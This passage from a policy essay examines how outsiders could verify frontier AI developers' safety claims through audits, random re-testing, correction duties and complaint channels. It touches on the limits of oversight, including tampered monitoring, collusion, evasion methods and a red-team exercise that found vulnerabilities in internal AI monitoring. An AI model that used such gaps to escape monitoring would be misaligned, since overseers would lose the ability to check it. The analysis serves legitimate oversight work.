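The finding on vague commitments matters more for self-rating than the totals do. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, and many relied on words such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues conclude that such language makes it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept a commitment. Vague terms also make it hard to prove that a developer has rated its own AI risk wrongly.

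Two of the developers loosened their wording while the researchers were working. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, including cyber thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded when it was released in July 2025. The final version, published in August, no longer contained them. Google DeepMind had given doubling the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous level of research ability, but later removed the number. Either company may have had a good reason, but without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening a commitment.

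Since the researchers read only the frameworks, a company with careful staff and a thin document would score badly. They also gave credit for having a threshold even if it was set too high. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) later reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Seven experts graded nine companies, and none scored above a C+. The index describes the newer frameworks as more complete but with "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

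Because developers control the wording of their capability thresholds, they will probably make fewer provable errors, but their ratings will also be less informative. No authority rules on what a threshold means, so a disagreement about one can go unresolved indefinitely.

### Four levels of assurance

Even with better wording, someone would still need to check the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would look at the whole company, because examining a well-protected public model would reveal little about a riskier one that staff use internally. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence a reader can place in an audit.

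| Level | Typical work | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months of tests on one system, with limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of tests, records and staff interviews across the company | Selective reporting of good results, and careless safety work | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
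| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, including hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

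The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-2 feasible by mid-2026, but expected AAL-3 and AAL-4 to need research and investment until at least 2027. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones.

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and would probably have accepted FLIR's description of its handshake. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and asks staff how they made a decision, which is closer to what the FLIR case needed.

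A narrower check covers only whether a developer follows its own framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, separate this from whether the framework is good enough. In their minimal version, an accounting firm applies the framework as written and the developer announces only that a review took place, so the public would learn very little. In a more ambitious version, the reviewer first turns the framework into a list of specific requirements to check.

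Preparing that list could be the most useful part. A reviewer doing this for OpenAI would have had to decide whether a High cyber rating was enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could then have settled the question before anyone knew which answer would be convenient for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Cost, secrecy, competence and capture

Large developers can afford these audits, but smaller ones may struggle because some costs don't fall with company size. Homewood and colleagues suggest a simpler review coordinated by one staff member. Time is a bigger difficulty, since a developer may replace a model before a months-long audit ends. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change, with a yearly review of governance, a new review after each major release, and automated monitoring of settings that change daily.

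Secrecy is a more serious objection, because an auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights or reveal a security flaw. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. One response is to have evaluators work inside the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The developer can then supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects and limit what they take out.

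Early trials suggest such access is useful. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

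Developers can also use secrecy to soften a report. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and would have the evaluator state whether the removals affect the conclusions. METR included such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

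Competent auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Tech Policy Press warns that real enforcement will be lacking if only the companies' own employees can audit these systems. Many experts also own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists contribute if they disclosed theirs. This seems a reasonable compromise for a few years, though the public would have to trust the lead auditor to notice a biased specialist.

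The objection with the least satisfactory reply is capture, in which auditors come to serve the company they are supposed to check. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work and what they can publish. An auditor may therefore soften a finding to keep its access. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and call for research on other ways to pay auditors, but don't choose one. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more audits.

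### Re-testing and who picks the auditor

Random re-testing carries over with one change. There are so few leading models that a regulator wouldn't need to choose among them, so an outsider should instead repeat a random selection of each developer's tests. Suppose a developer runs 50 tests and misreports five. An outsider who repeats ten at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one of those five, and the developer can't know in advance which tests will be repeated. Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments as an option, which would resemble the surprise visits in Gujarat.

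The outsider would need to repeat some tests exactly and run others with better elicitation. If an exact repeat gives a different result, the developer may have misreported its result. A higher score with better elicitation shows that the developer underestimated the model, perhaps honestly. Old ratings also need re-testing because elicitation improves. METR's template has the developer reassess its most capable models on sale at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a stronger model is due within a month.

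Developers can still refuse many outside tests. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Re-testing would have to be required by law to work on a reluctant developer.

Having someone other than the developer choose the auditor should carry over well, because auditors who want to be hired again face much the same pressure in any industry. New laws only partly adopt this. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, but neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither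 the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the report. But the developer still hires the auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old arrangement. California passed a law in September 2026 letting the state designate qualified verifiers, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers don't have to use one.

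*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists proposals closer to Gujarat's new arrangement, including pooled funding, rotating assignments from a regulator's roster of auditors, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Qualified auditors are scarce, and frequent rotation would waste the months each team spends learning a developer's systems. A regulator could instead assign an auditor for three years, the limit Gujarat already applied, and have a second team repeat part of the work.

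### Corrections and confessions

A duty to correct past statements carries over almost unchanged, and it may be more valuable for AI than for export control because a model's measured ability can change after release. BIS required FLIR to report any material change to the information it had given officials. A similar rule could require an AI developer to revise a published rating within, say, 30 days of learning that a new tool raises a model's test score above the threshold, or that a safeguard it described wasn't running.

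Anthropic has made some corrections without such a rule. After reviewing two Anthropic reports in spring 2026, METR expected the company to revise the public versions, and said it would publish another review if the changes materially affected its opinions. Anthropic also disclosed the long gap in its biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 the filters didn't run on the company's human feedback platforms, to which about 50,000 people had access. A less candid developer could have said nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse when their assumptions stop being true, so that an uncorrected statement would at least lose the auditor's support.

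Discounts for self-disclosure mostly fail in the United States for now because the penalties are already small. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a developer facing SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and a 20% chance of getting caught would pay $200,000 if it confessed. Neither sum is likely to matter to a company of OpenAI's size, which has more to fear from the headlines and lawsuits that a confession may bring. A regulator could accept a confidential report first and delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem. Discounts are more likely to work in the EU, where the maximum fine rises with a company's turnover.

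### Rulings and complaints

Governments can't yet issue official rulings on whether a model has crossed a developer's risk threshold, as they do for export classifications. BIS can classify a laser because the government wrote the control list, but no government wrote OpenAI's definition of High. Governments would first have to agree on common thresholds. Even then, a ruling would apply only to one version of a model with particular tools and safeguards, and the developer might already have replaced that model if the ruling took as long as the State Department's once did.

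Recent US practice also lacks the openness that lets other companies learn from rulings. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House went through its unpublished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models.

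Rulings on wording are more promising. An official could have decided what OpenAI's "in conjunction with" clause required by reading the framework, without testing the model. Since SB 53 makes developers follow their frameworks, California could let them ask the attorney general what an unclear commitment requires, and it could publish the answers.

Challenges by rivals carry over only with substantial changes. OnlineDoctor could take Dermanostic to court. According to Wilson Sonsini, however, the Illinois and California laws leave penalties to the attorney general, and Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems, and a rival AI developer can test a public model but can't see internal evidence. A complaint is also hard to interpret when it comes from a company with commercial interests on both sides, as Amazon's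 report about Anthropic's model shows.

Independent researchers have fewer commercial motives but depend on the developer for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and cites calls for a safe harbour to protect them. Employees can see much more than outside researchers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to staff who use it. Covered employees can also call the attorney general's hotline.

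A regulator could accept complaints from rivals, researchers and employees, with a fixed deadline for answering each serious one. Complainants would not need the right to sue, and the regulator could demand the internal evidence that most of them lack. Someone at FLIR who had seen the internal presentations could have used such a channel in 2013.
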